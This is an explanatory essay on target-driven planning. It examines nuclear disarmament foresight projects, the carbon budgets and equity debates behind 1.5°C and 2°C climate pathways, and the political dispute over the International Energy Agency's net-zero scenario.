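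Robinson's version of backcasting produces a route from the present to a target, but the three-horizons method doesn't require one. Horizon 2045 planned to work toward its goal by trial and error, testing interventions cheaply and dropping those that showed little promise. This approach suits a poorly understood problem but makes it hard to tell whether the project is on schedule.

To understand the present system, the team collected historical cases in which people had changed nuclear policy or tried and failed. It also drew a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some chains of arrows return to their starting point. The diagram shows behaviour and beliefs instead of ministries and treaties. In the project's account, deterrence is circular because leaders who believe that nuclear threats prevent nuclear war keep their weapons, which drives competition with rivals,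 and that competition gives everyone another reason to keep them.

The team also concluded that measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war can hinder disarmament unless governments tie them to the goal of abolition, because they make the existing system safer and so easier to live with. Nunn's "base camp" would carry the same risk if governments stopped there.

### From deterrence to security

Horizon 2045 began as an attempt to discredit and replace deterrence theory. After the COVID-19 pandemic, wildfires and political upheaval, the team decided that nuclear weapons did not help against the most pressing dangers people faced. It turned to "a fundamental reimagining of global security", in which security would mean protecting the environment and future generations as well as the state.

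The team had also meant to start with a story about a world without nuclear weapons, but put that off and wrote seven accounts of cultural change instead. In one, societies learn to manage the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space as common property. The team added that abolition did not depend on any of these changes.

By 2023 Horizon 2045 had returned to the end state. Its *Framework for Change* argues that most disarmament work pushes away from the present without offering a "pull" towards anything. Similar to Drell's reasoning, it holds that policymakers can easily dismiss a ban as unrealistic while nobody has described it in detail. The team therefore wanted to write a blueprint, backcast from it, and produce scenarios of alternative pathways to a lasting prohibition.

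The three scenarios in its later Foresight Radar have a broader purpose. The radar is an online tool with more than 500 signs of change, which an international network of contributors helped to collect. According to *Exploring the Future of Human and Planetary Security*, by Envisioning, the company that built the tool, the radar arranges these signs across six levels of security, from the individual to the planet. Cascio's scenarios describe three diverging worlds in 2045. Horizon 2045 recommends them to leaders who want strategies that hold up under uncertainty, which is the purpose of exploratory scenarios. Someone who wants to keep nuclear weapons could use them too.

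### Who was in the room

Horizon 2045 called its group "purposefully diverse", and its members' professions were varied. Center for Complexity's *Core B—The Polycene* mentions designers, ethicists, philosophers and "cultural influencers" working with security experts. The advisory group came from foundations and charities, and the only military institution in the project's credits is the US Naval Postgraduate School. People's beliefs can't be inferred from their employers, but the project held from the start that the story of nuclear deterrence was "fundamentally flawed", and it later wrote of "the nuclear deterrence myth".

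The same documents record that people in the nuclear field hold "mutually exclusive" views on whether nuclear weapons provide security and whether a world without them is desirable. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (Scoblic, 2023) sorts American experts into four schools. One wants the United States to be able to win at every level of a nuclear war. Another wants a secure retaliatory force with a range of options, and a third wants only enough weapons to deter an attack on the homeland. Horizon 2045 belongs with the fourth school, which wants abolition.

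There are still good reasons to start from a commitment. One expert told Scoblic that deterrence theory had not changed in 70 years. A group that had to settle the argument over deterrence first would never get round to designing inspections for a disarmed world. A detailed design would also give sceptics something definite to criticise. NTI's research suggests that most people want a world without nuclear weapons but think it impossible, mainly because they have almost never seen a positive story about one. Williams argued that a small circle of experts has controlled the subject for too long, so bringing in outsiders was one of the aims.

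But Horizon 2045 starts by assuming that deterrence is a myth, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes in deterrence. Its best argument is that nobody can test whether deterrence works. Scoblic makes a similar point with three numbers from the scholar Francis Gavin: two atomic bombs used in war, nine nuclear-armed states and no nuclear wars. Deterrence may explain the lack of nuclear wars, or the world may have been lucky. But if deterrence can't be tested, nobody can show that it is a myth either, and Horizon 2045 claims this as confidently as its opponents claim that deterrence works.

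A government that fears invasion can agree with everything the project writes about pandemics and the climate and still want nuclear protection, so redefining security does not solve the problem. Williams recognised that some governments might conclude from the war in Ukraine that nuclear weapons are useful, because they limited the response to Russia's invasion. According to the project, a new system would require leaders to believe that the risks of nuclear weapons outweigh any security benefit. The project most needs to convince leaders who don't believe this, but they had no part in choosing the future it describes, unlike the political opponents who wrote scenarios together at Mont Fleur in South Africa. The team hoped that supporters of deterrence would explore its map, which lists their beliefs as unproven assumptions, and find opposing considerations there.

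Scoblic, with help from N Square's staff, ran a different kind of exercise, in which experts imagined nuclear dangers in 2043 without any goal to reach. It produced four scenarios meant to show how little anyone knows about the future. Members of any of the four schools could have taken part without giving up their positions, but no one can learn from such an exercise what to aim for.

### Effects up to 2026

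Neither *Crossroads* nor Horizon 2045 has had a documented effect on any government's nuclear policy. Participants instead report effects on people who work in the field. *After Eight* (2023), N Square's assessment of its own impact, lists 122 fellows, 337 active members of its online network and 1,553 newsletter subscribers under *Growing a Network and Expanding Engagement*. N Square also reported a shift in the field's "mindsets and culture", which is much harder to check. It then announced that it would merge with Horizon 2045 from January 2024.

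Since then Horizon 2045 has trained people through a fellowship that it runs with Ploughshares, one of N Square's original funders. In *The Emerging Voices of Planetary Security*, Penrose (2025), one of the fellows, describes asking 37 early-career specialists, from fields including climate and finance, what would shape the future of nuclear security. Penrose condensed about 250 factors into a map of 47, in which arms control had the most connections. Eleven of the specialists then spent three hours writing scenarios that reached into the 2070s, with one group assigned no change and the others marginal, adaptive or radical change. In *How Looking Into the Future Helps Reevaluate the Present*, Sandifer (2025) recounts how a later group of fellows learned to prepare a response for whichever future occurs, which is a useful skill, but one that a government intending to keep its nuclear weapons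 needs just as much.

The United States and Russia let New START expire without a successor, so any influence on their thinking has not yet shown in their actions. But seven years is early to judge a 25-year project, and officials who change their minds rarely credit a workshop.

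## Climate pathways that start from a temperature limit

In 2015 almost all governments agreed on a limit to global warming, whereas they have never agreed on a date for abolishing nuclear weapons. Climate modellers work backwards from that limit in far more detail than anyone has for disarmament, with figures for energy use, forests and incomes in each region of the world. The resulting pathways are still controversial, because an agreed limit does not determine who should cut emissions, how fast, or how much they may leave for later generations to clean up.

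### How 2°C and 1.5°C became political goals

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* recounts, does not define danger. Forster's *1.5°C* (2022) reports that the economist William Nordhaus had already suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2°C would take the world past anything human civilisation had experienced. Conditions outside past experience may well be harmful, but this rule of thumb does not show that serious harm starts at 2°C.

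An advisory council to the German government took up the 2°C limit in 1995, and in June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers became the first political body to adopt it. DeSmog (2022) quotes their decision, which paired the limit with a ceiling of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. By current best estimates, that concentration would eventually cause nearly 3°C of warming, so the two limits were inconsistent. Later agreements kept only the temperature limit.

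IDDRI, a French policy institute, concluded that neither compelling scientific evidence nor an informed choice by negotiators explains why governments adopted 2°C. Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg, in *Governing by targets*, give science a larger role at the start but also found that the target spread from Europe to the rest of the world without a broad debate. An arbitrary number can still be useful. Carbon Brief calls 2°C "climate change's speed limit", which is a fair comparison because a town needs to set a specific speed limit even though the danger doesn't jump just above it.

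The 1.5°C limit came from small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to the sea. They campaigned for it at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 and afterwards. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, so countries that disagreed about how much damage was acceptable could sign the same text.

### From a temperature to a carbon budget

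Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming reaches the limit.

Suppose that the budget *B* is 500 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) and that emissions *E* are 40 Gt a year. At a constant rate, the budget lasts 12½ years. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, total emissions are the area of a triangle with height *E* and base *T*, which is *ET*/2. Setting this equal to the budget gives

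*T* = 2*B*/*E* = 2 × 500/40 = 25 years.

If we assume that people will later take 200 Gt back out of the air, they can emit 700 Gt first, and *T* becomes 2 × 700/40 = 35 years. The assumption adds ten years to *T*, even though no one has removed anything yet. It also means that warming exceeds the limit, by roughly a tenth of a degree in this case, until the removal is complete.

The real budget for 1.5°C is now much smaller than 500 Gt. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November, put it at 150 Gt and projected emissions of 43.3 Gt for the year. Fossil emissions fell slightly in 2026 because the conflict in Iran reduced oil use, but peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia pushed the total to a record, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The table's budgets for higher limits come from the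 project's previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026).

| Warming limit | Budget left | Years to zero in a straight line, from 43.3 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 Gt | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 525 Gt | 24 |
| 2°C | 1,055 Gt | 49 |

Many governments have promised net zero emissions by 2050. Cutting emissions in a straight line from today's level to zero in 2050 is no longer fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it is fast enough for 1.7°C.

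These budgets are estimates, and the one for 1.5°C is now so small that the uncertainty matters a lot. CarbonCopy's *At Bonn Conference, Scientists Warn 1.5°C Threshold Could Be Breached* reported that another team estimated 130 Gt at the beginning of 2026. The 20 Gt difference is only about half a year of emissions, but more than a tenth of what remains.

### Finding the cheapest pathway

Countless pathways would use up the same budget. To choose among them, modellers use an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins the economy, energy, land use and climate. They usually look for the pathway that stays within the budget at the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the problem is to

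minimise Σ *C*(*r*, *t*, *a*) / (1 + *ρ*)ᵗ

subject to Σ [*b*(*r*, *t*) − *a*(*r*, *t*)] ≤ *B*

where both sums run over all regions and years, and

- *r* is a region and *t* is the number of years from now;
- *b*(*r*, *t*) is what the region would emit in that year without any climate policy;
- *a*(*r*, *t*), or *a* for short, is the amount it avoids or removes, which is what the calculation has to determine;
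- *C* is the cost of doing so;
- *ρ* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year of delay;
- *B* is the carbon budget.

Looking for the cheapest pathway determines where countries cut emissions. If avoiding one more tonne costs $20 in India and $100 in Germany, avoiding it in India instead of Germany saves $80 and leaves warming unchanged. The cheapest pathway has no such savings left, so the last tonne avoided must cost the same everywhere. This amounts to a single global carbon price, which many modellers assume from the start.

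The discount rate determines when emissions fall in these models. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in fifty years counts as a cost of $17 today at a discount rate of 5%, but $122 at a rate of 1%. A high rate therefore makes it look cheaper to delay cuts and remove the carbon dioxide later. In *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) call the choice of rate an ethical decision as well as a technical one. Many of these researchers build or use such models.

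Some models, such as GCAM and IMAGE, solve one period after another rather than optimising the whole century at once. Modellers adjust the carbon price until total emissions fit the budget. These models still favour whatever is cheapest at that price.

The International Energy Agency's net-zero roadmap starts from the 1.5°C limit, which governments chose. But governments never agreed at a climate conference on the discount rate, or that lowest cost should determine which country acts first.

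### Describing society separately from climate policy

The cost of cutting emissions also depends on how many people there are, how rich they are and how well their governments cooperate. Most modellers take these assumptions from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories about how societies could develop this century. Harris gives their names in *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*, and they are listed below with a rough guide to what each implies.

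| Pathway | The society it describes | Cutting emissions | Adapting to warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1: Sustainability | Greener, healthier, better educated and less unequal | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2: Middle of the Road | Recent trends roughly continue | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3: Regional Rivalry | Countries compete and cooperate little | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4: Inequality | Gaps widen within and between countries | Easier | Harder |
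| SSP5: Fossil-fuelled Development | Fast growth that runs on coal, oil and gas | Harder | Easier |

The stories deliberately leave out climate policy so that a modeller can apply limits of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C to one society and see how the cost changes, or apply one limit to several societies. Some combinations seem unattainable. In *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues found that the database behind the latest international assessment has no SSP3 scenario that keeps warming below 2.5°C.

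Few readers will see futures called "Sustainability" and "Regional Rivalry" as equally good options, even though on paper each pathway only describes a society that could come about. The sustainability pathway, SSP1, also combines several things that don't have to go together, much as the British Foresight futures did. A society could protect its forests and still be very unequal, or share wealth widely and eat more meat every year. People who think rich countries' economies should stop growing won't find the future they want in SSP1, because its economy keeps growing.

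Scheifinger and colleagues checked whether scenarios built on SSP1, which assumes greater equality, give every region enough energy for housing. None of the scenarios met the stricter of their two thresholds. They suggest that better insulation and appliances may explain this, because people would need less energy to live equally well. If so, the shortfall would be harmless, provided the efficiency gains reach the poorest households.

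SSP1 therefore works well for studying how much easier climate policy would be in such a society. It is less suitable as a picture of the future everyone should want. Modellers have compared visions of that kind by running the same model under several worldviews.

### Who makes the cuts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, received 2,425 scenarios for its Sixth Assessment Report and used 1,202 of them. To qualify, a scenario had to be based on a model and run to 2100. In April 2022 the panel reported that greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The 43% figure was the median of 97 scenarios, most of which fell between 34% and 60%. The panel called itself "neutral" about the assumptions behind the scenarios and noted that most made no explicit assumptions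 about global equity.

Later that year, governments at the UN climate conference in Egypt cited the figure as what the 1.5°C limit "requires", as Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) point out in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*. The governments were treating a summary of model results as something countries should achieve.

In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024) examined what such pathways imply for different parts of the world. They took the 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and divide the world into ten regions, and compared the regions' incomes, energy use and emissions up to 2050. Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023) had published the main results in a summary with the same title:

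- Income per head in 2050 is about $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $18,000 in South Asia. The developing countries' average is still below what developed countries have today.
- A North American uses six to eight times as much energy as someone in sub-Saharan Africa. This includes solar and wind power, so limits on fossil fuels alone do not explain the gap.
- North America still uses more coal per head than most developing regions, while sub-Saharan Africa uses none.
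- In the 1.5°C pathways, 65% to 85% of the carbon dioxide that forests and storage sites take up before the world reaches net zero is in developing countries.

Kanitkar and Jayaraman add that sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, makes the fastest cuts between 2020 and 2030. A 2°C limit allows more emissions than a 1.5°C limit, but much of the benefit goes to developed countries, which burn more fossil fuel, while the regions that use the least energy gain little.

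They attribute these results partly to minimising cost. If planting trees in Asia costs less than replacing gas in North America, the model plants the trees first. Another cause is Negishi weighting, which modellers use when they maximise welfare instead of minimising cost. An extra $100 does more good for a poor family than for a rich one, so a model that counted everyone's welfare equally would produce enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Negishi weights prevent this by counting the welfare of rich regions more heavily, so that an extra dollar has the same value everywhere. Kanitkar and Jayaraman object that this preserves today's inequality.

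The low incomes and the uneven cuts are separate complaints. Africa's low income in 2050 mostly reflects the economic projections that modellers start from, before they apply any climate limit. It may even be optimistic as a forecast, because inequality in SSP2 falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years, according to Pachauri and colleagues. But $9,000 a head is hard to defend as a goal. The modellers produced something closer to a forecast, but the critics are right to judge the results as goals once governments treat them as requirements. The location of the cuts, by contrast, follows directly from the decision to minimise cost.

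### The modellers' replies

Economists usually defend cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest on the grounds that the country where the cuts happen need not pay for them. Germany could pay for a solar farm in India, and both countries would be better off than if Germany made a more expensive cut at home. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the IPCC's cost-effective pathways as "agnostic" about who should finance them, and calculates fair contributions for each region separately. When other researchers proposed a more extreme division of the costs, Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues (2023) welcomed it in *Response to comment on Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* as further support for their conclusion that rich regions can afford to invest much more than poor ones.

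This defence depends on the payments being made. Pachauri and colleagues estimate the transfers needed at between a few hundred billion dollars and trillions, and acknowledge political opposition to them. If rich countries refuse to pay but still hold poor countries to the emission cuts, India will face very high costs even if the pathway is the cheapest for the world as a whole.

Scheifinger and colleagues tested whether the models themselves prevent fair outcomes. They turned five theories of justice into rules that a computer could check, such as requiring worse-off regions to gain the most or every region to reach a minimum. They applied the rules to household energy, transport energy and meat consumption in 574 scenarios. Depending on how strict the thresholds were, 71% to 86% of scenarios satisfied at least one rule for household energy. Improvement for the worst off was the most common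 pattern, and an upper limit on consumption was the rarest. No type of model ruled out any of the theories, so they concluded that the results depend mainly on the story modellers start from, usually SSP2.

That is good evidence that modellers could produce fairer pathways with the tools they have, but weaker evidence that the existing pathways are fair. One of the five rules only requires total consumption to rise, so a scenario could pass even if the richest region received the whole increase. The test also leaves out income and the division of emission cuts, which were central to the original complaint.

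By 2026 the two sides agreed on much. Pachauri and colleagues accept that minimising cost is a value judgement and that it sidelines fairness unless somebody adds it explicitly. They also acknowledge that most modelling groups are in Europe, North America and Japan. In the sample that Kanitkar and colleagues analysed, two institutes, one in Austria and one in Germany, supplied 49% of the scenarios, while the only model from a developing country, Brazil's, supplied 6%. The Austrian institute also ran the database to which everyone submitted their scenarios.

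### Dividing the budget by other rules

A planner can also divide the carbon budget first and let each country decide how to stay within its share. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) lists several rules for dividing it. Under equal shares per head, each country's share of the budget equals its share of the world's population. Under "grandfathering", countries receive shares in proportion to their current emissions. Other rules assign more of the effort to countries that can afford it.

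The choice of rule makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a rich country with 100 million people emits 15 tonnes per head and a poor country with 900 million people emits one tonne per head, and that they have 24 Gt to divide. The straight-line formula then gives these results:

| Rule | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 15 Gt, zero in 20 years | 9 Gt, zero in 20 years |
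| Equal shares per head | 2.4 Gt, zero in about 3 years | 21.6 Gt, zero in 48 years |

Grandfathering gives both countries the same deadline but gives each person in the rich country fifteen times as much of the budget as each person in the poor one. Equal shares remove this gap but leave the rich country three years to rebuild its entire energy system. If the rule also counted past emissions, the rich country might have no budget left.

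Kanitkar and Jayaraman built alternative pathways with almost the same total emissions up to 2050 as the IPCC's median pathways, but with faster cuts in developed countries to give developing countries more time. In another version, energy use per head converges on the same level everywhere by 2050, and each country stays within its fair share of the carbon budget. Germany would then have to reach net zero by 2039, instead of its official target of 2045, to give the world an even chance of staying below 1.7°C.

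These pathways show that a fairer division is arithmetically compatible with the limit, but not that Germany could rebuild its power stations, factories and heating systems in time. Integrated assessment models are good at assessing that kind of question, so the most useful pathways would probably fix fair shares first and then use these models to find the cheapest way to meet them.

Pachauri and colleagues describe how the European Union's scientific advisers compared model pathways for feasibility and fairness. The advisers recommended that the EU cut its emissions by 90% to 95% between 1990 and 2040. This was a larger cut than in the median pathway, because Europe has emitted so much in the past. Even this cut would not meet Europe's whole obligation, so they also recommended that the EU support cuts in other countries.

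### How carbon removal entered the pathways

The IPCC's pathways for 1.5°C rely heavily on removing carbon. Jayaraman and colleagues found that, in these pathways, capture technology stores between 171 and 474 Gt of carbon dioxide before the world reaches net zero, and forests and other land absorb another 9 to 163 Gt. Some of the captured gas probably comes from power station chimneys, and capturing it there only prevents new emissions. Even so, the total can exceed the entire remaining carbon budget.

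Critics argue that carbon removal on this scale entered climate policy through the models, without any parliament deciding to rely on it. Modellers had assigned it a cost and a potential, and with a high discount rate and a target for 2100, the cheapest pathway was often to emit more now and remove the carbon later. Governments could then point to the pathways as evidence that their targets were still achievable. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters published an early criticism in 2016, and Kanitkar and Jayaraman share the concern that the prospect of removal delays cuts in fossil fuel use.

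The first part of this argument is convincing, because the amount of removal changes when modellers change their assumptions. Pachauri and colleagues report that lower discount rates lead to earlier cuts and less removal. Limiting peak warming instead of the temperature in 2100 has a similar effect. It is much harder to show that governments delayed because of the models. They had plenty of other reasons to avoid unpopular cuts and might have delayed anyway.

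According to the Global Carbon Project, new methods of removing carbon dioxide, such as machines that filter it from the air, still remove only about two million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that rate, removing 200 Gt would take more than 90,000 years. Forest planting removes much more, but only enough to offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

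Planting on a much larger scale would compete with farming. African Arguments' *Modelling injustice* describes a study that found carbon removal through land use places a disproportionate burden on developing countries and threatens their food supply. In backcasting terms, most of the models have a constraint on carbon but none on food. Their users can calculate how many people would go hungry in a given pathway, but the pathway does not have to prevent hunger.

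Objecting to carbon removal altogether has become difficult, because the world is about to use up the budget for 1.5°C. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2030. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a breach unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even the agency's "lowest possible" overshoot scenario has warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C mid-century, then fall to 1.5°C by 2100 with the help of removal. Emissions would have to fall by 45% by 2035, whereas countries' current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

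The UN programme considers this scenario consistent with the Paris Agreement, but 1.5°C, which governments used to treat as a ceiling, is now a temperature to return to after exceeding it. Cooling would not bring back a species that died out at 1.8°C, and it might not restore the land an island state had lost. Critics who said the promise of carbon removal would make it easier to delay emissions cuts can reasonably feel vindicated, but ending the century at 1.5°C now depends on removal more than ever.

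### The scenarios for the next assessment

Climate models take so much computing power that research teams can test only a handful of emissions scenarios, and the choice of scenarios affects which futures governments come to see as possible. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), introduces the new set ahead of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report, which is expected around 2028 or 2029. The new set covers a narrower range than the last one. Its highest scenario has lower emissions than its predecessor, although warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Its lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C.

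*CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a summary on an online forum, attributes the lower top end of the emissions range largely to climate policy and to cheap renewable energy and batteries, which have made very high coal use implausible. It puts warming under current policies at about 2.9°C. Some scenarios still rely on large amounts of carbon removal.

Modellers have set up a new open database for the report's wider collection of pathways. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites teams to contribute and links to an open letter from the relevant chapter's authors requesting national as well as global scenarios. National scenarios could bring in countries that have no global model of their own. Kanitkar and Jayaraman want the IPCC to go further and accept scenarios with no underlying model, because the last assessment's rules could exclude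 a pathway that divided the carbon budget fairly but ended in 2050.

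## The political dispute over the energy agency's net-zero scenario

Governments said the 1.5°C limit "requires" a 43% emissions cut, a figure that began as the median of 97 scenarios. In 2021 a sentence about oil and gas fields in an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario report changed its meaning in much the same way and caused far more trouble. Industrialised countries founded the Paris-based agency after the oil crisis of the 1970s to protect their energy supplies. By 2026 the United States was threatening to leave the IEA over the scenario behind that sentence.

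### Working back from 2050

Before hosting the 2021 UN climate conference, Britain asked the IEA what the 1.5°C limit would mean for the energy sector. The IEA responded in May 2021 with a roadmap called *Net Zero by 2050*, which *AI 2040* later cited as a precedent. In the roadmap, the energy sector reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. According to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the path to that goal must also bring modern energy to everyone and greatly reduce air pollution.

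The agency worked out more than 400 dated milestones. The following examples come from two trade-press summaries, the Energy Institute's *IEA's 'net zero roadmap' calls for an end to new oil* and Electrical Review's *Narrow path to net zero, but fossil fuels need to go now*:

- 2021: no investment in new fossil fuel supply, and no new coal power stations without carbon capture
- 2025: no new gas boilers
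- 2030: 630 gigawatts of new solar power and 390 of new wind power a year
- 2035: no new petrol or diesel cars
- 2040: no net emissions from electricity

Many of these dates make sense given how long equipment lasts. If a car runs for fifteen years, carmakers have to sell the last petrol model by 2035 for petrol cars to be off the roads by 2050. If a boiler lasts twenty-five years, the last fossil-fuel boiler has to be installed by 2025.

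The IEA's other main scenarios are exploratory. They have no target and project forward from today's policies. The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in force, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds firm plans that governments have not yet made law. In the agency's example of Japanese fuel standards, both scenarios assume that new cars will meet the 2030 standard of about 4 litres per 100 kilometres. Current Policies then holds the figure there, while Stated Policies assumes that Japan keeps tightening the standard, to about 3 litres by 2050.

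The warming figures below come from the 2026 edition, as given in the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*.

| Scenario | Starting point | Target | Warming in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Laws and measures in force | None | 2°C |
| Stated Policies | The same, plus firm plans | None | 1.9°C |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | The target | Net-zero energy emissions in 2050 | Just below 1.7°C |

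The differences in 2050 are small because most of the warming by then comes from emissions that all three scenarios share, but the differences grow later. In the net-zero scenario, warming falls back below 1.5°C by 2100.

### One sentence about oil fields

The IEA wrote that, apart from projects companies had already committed to, there are "no new oil and gas fields approved for development in our pathway". Axios reported in *IEA* (2021) that activists were citing the roadmap on the day it came out.

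An oil field produces less as it empties. If existing fields produce 100 million barrels a day and their output falls by 4% a year, they will produce about 66 million after ten years. No new fields are needed if demand falls just as fast. But in the 2026 Stated Policies Scenario, demand in 2035 is still just over 101 million barrels a day, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. If governments banned new fields and demand stayed that high, the world would be about 35 million barrels a day short. Advice against new fields could therefore cause a severe shortage if it omits the condition that demand must fall as fast as output.

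IISD's *Zeroing In*, a guide for banks and investors from a Canada-based think tank, attributes the finding to "the arithmetic of 1.5°C" rather than to the IEA's modelling choices. This is only partly right, because how much oil fits into a carbon budget also depends on how much coal people burn and how much carbon dioxide they later remove, and modellers have to choose both.

### How the condition disappears

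People who repeated the IEA's finding often meant one of three different things:

1. There is a pathway to net zero by 2050 in which nobody approves a new field.
2. There is no pathway to net zero by 2050 in which anybody approves a new field.
3. Nobody should approve a new field.

The IEA's sentence makes only the first claim. The second would require evidence that no other pathway works. According to Offshore Energy, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said at the launch that each country would have to design its own strategy. Yet *IEA says ending new oil and gas exploration today* (Smith, 2021) called an end to exploration "the only viable climate path" in its headline.

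The third claim also requires a judgement that the goal is worth its cost. In its headline, the Energy Institute presented the agency as calling for an end to exploration, but the first sentence of the article kept the "if". In the Fortune article *Stop oil and gas exploration this year to reach net zero*, Mellor (2021) kept the goal but wrote that new projects "must end this year".

The condition goes missing partly because it is only three words at the end of the original sentence, "in our pathway", and a headline writer can cut them without breaking the grammar. The first milestone was also news because it was due immediately, whereas the goal was twenty-nine years away and already familiar to most readers. Campaigners already accepted the goal, so they had no reason to keep repeating it. Opponents had a reason to leave it out, because they could attack the milestone more easily if it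 was presented as a recommendation rather than the result of a calculation.

The IEA gave readers some reason to take the roadmap as a recommendation. Birol called the goal "our best chance of tackling climate change" and spoke of a pathway to a "brighter future". He was recommending the target as well as using it as the scenario's starting point.

Governments can also make a milestone permanent by adopting it as a goal in its own right. The IEA says its roadmap and a 2023 update played a key role when the 2023 UN climate conference set goals of tripling renewable capacity and doubling the pace of efficiency improvements by 2030. These had been steps towards net zero, and the IEA reports that its latest scenario "still achieves" them. A government could now pursue these goals without deciding anything about 2050.

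Campaigners can sometimes legitimately drop the condition. If a government has promised net zero by 2050, they can point to the promise and argue that the steps follow from it. They still have to show that no other route exists, but they don't have to defend the goal again. This argument doesn't work against a government that rejects the goal.

### The American threat to leave

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, rejects the IEA's net-zero scenario. In July 2025 he told Bloomberg that the United States would either change how the agency operated or leave it (AlCircle, *US threatens to leave International Energy Agency over net zero policy*). At a meeting of energy ministers in Paris in February 2026, he gave the agency about a year to move away from net zero, which he called a "destructive illusion" (Washington Examiner, *Chris Wright gives IEA one year to ditch 'net-zero' climate agenda*,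 2026). He wanted it to stop acting like a "climate advocacy organization" (Le Gentil and Camut, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*, 2026).

European leaders defended the agency as a "trusted pillar" of the energy world, Euronews (2026) reported. Wright repeated the threat to leave the IEA in September, saying he would much rather reform it. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), so the threat was serious. The oil industry had also criticised the agency's attention to climate change.

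"We don't need a net-zero scenario, that's ridiculous, that's never going to happen," Wright said in February. The scenario describes what reaching net zero by 2050 would take, and Wright could learn from it even if he is right that the world won't get there. It also contains some of the best evidence for his view. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a comparison of energy projections by an American research institute, calculates that emissions in the scenario fall by an average of 13.4% a year until 2050. They fell by 5% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

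A better American objection concerns investment. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, warned that aspirational scenarios could misdirect "political and financial capital". If investors mistake a net-zero pathway for a forecast and stop funding oil fields while demand stays high, the shortage in the example above could happen. This is a good reason to label scenarios clearly, but a weaker reason to stop publishing them, since investors also need to know what happens to their oil fields if governments do keep their promises.

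### The 2025 and 2026 Outlooks

The IEA publishes its scenarios each year in the *World Energy Outlook*. It dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in November 2025. Energi Media's *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* reported that oil and gas demand in this scenario rises until 2050 and warming reaches about 3°C. Carbon Brief's *IEA* noted that the 2025 Outlook discusses the Current Policies Scenario before any other.

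The agency said it brought the scenario back because the pandemic and the energy crisis, which had made current policies a poor guide, were over. Birol added that governments' policies now diverged widely. Both reasons are plausible, but the pandemic had been over for some time, and the scenario returned four months after Wright's interview. American pressure probably played some part, though the agency has not said so in anything it has published.

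There is a good case for the scenario, whatever brought it back, because people need to know what happens if governments pass no more laws. But the IEA assumes that obstacles such as weak grids slow the spread of new technology, so the scenario is not a neutral baseline and tends to show slower adoption than recent years have seen. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* observes that some readers took it for the most likely future. That mistake also leaves out a condition, which is that governments do nothing more.

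The IEA dropped a different scenario in 2025, one in which every country meets its climate pledges in full. The agency said an update would have been incomplete because many governments had not yet submitted new pledges. It also added a new normative scenario in which poor countries reach universal access to electricity by 2035 and to clean cooking by 2040. Campaigners objected in Scoop's *Big Miss By The IEA In Latest WEO Report* that governments had agreed at the UN to end energy poverty by 2030. The agency had based its later dates on the fastest progress countries had made in the past. It was willing to move the clean cooking goal to a date it considered achievable, but not the net-zero goal.

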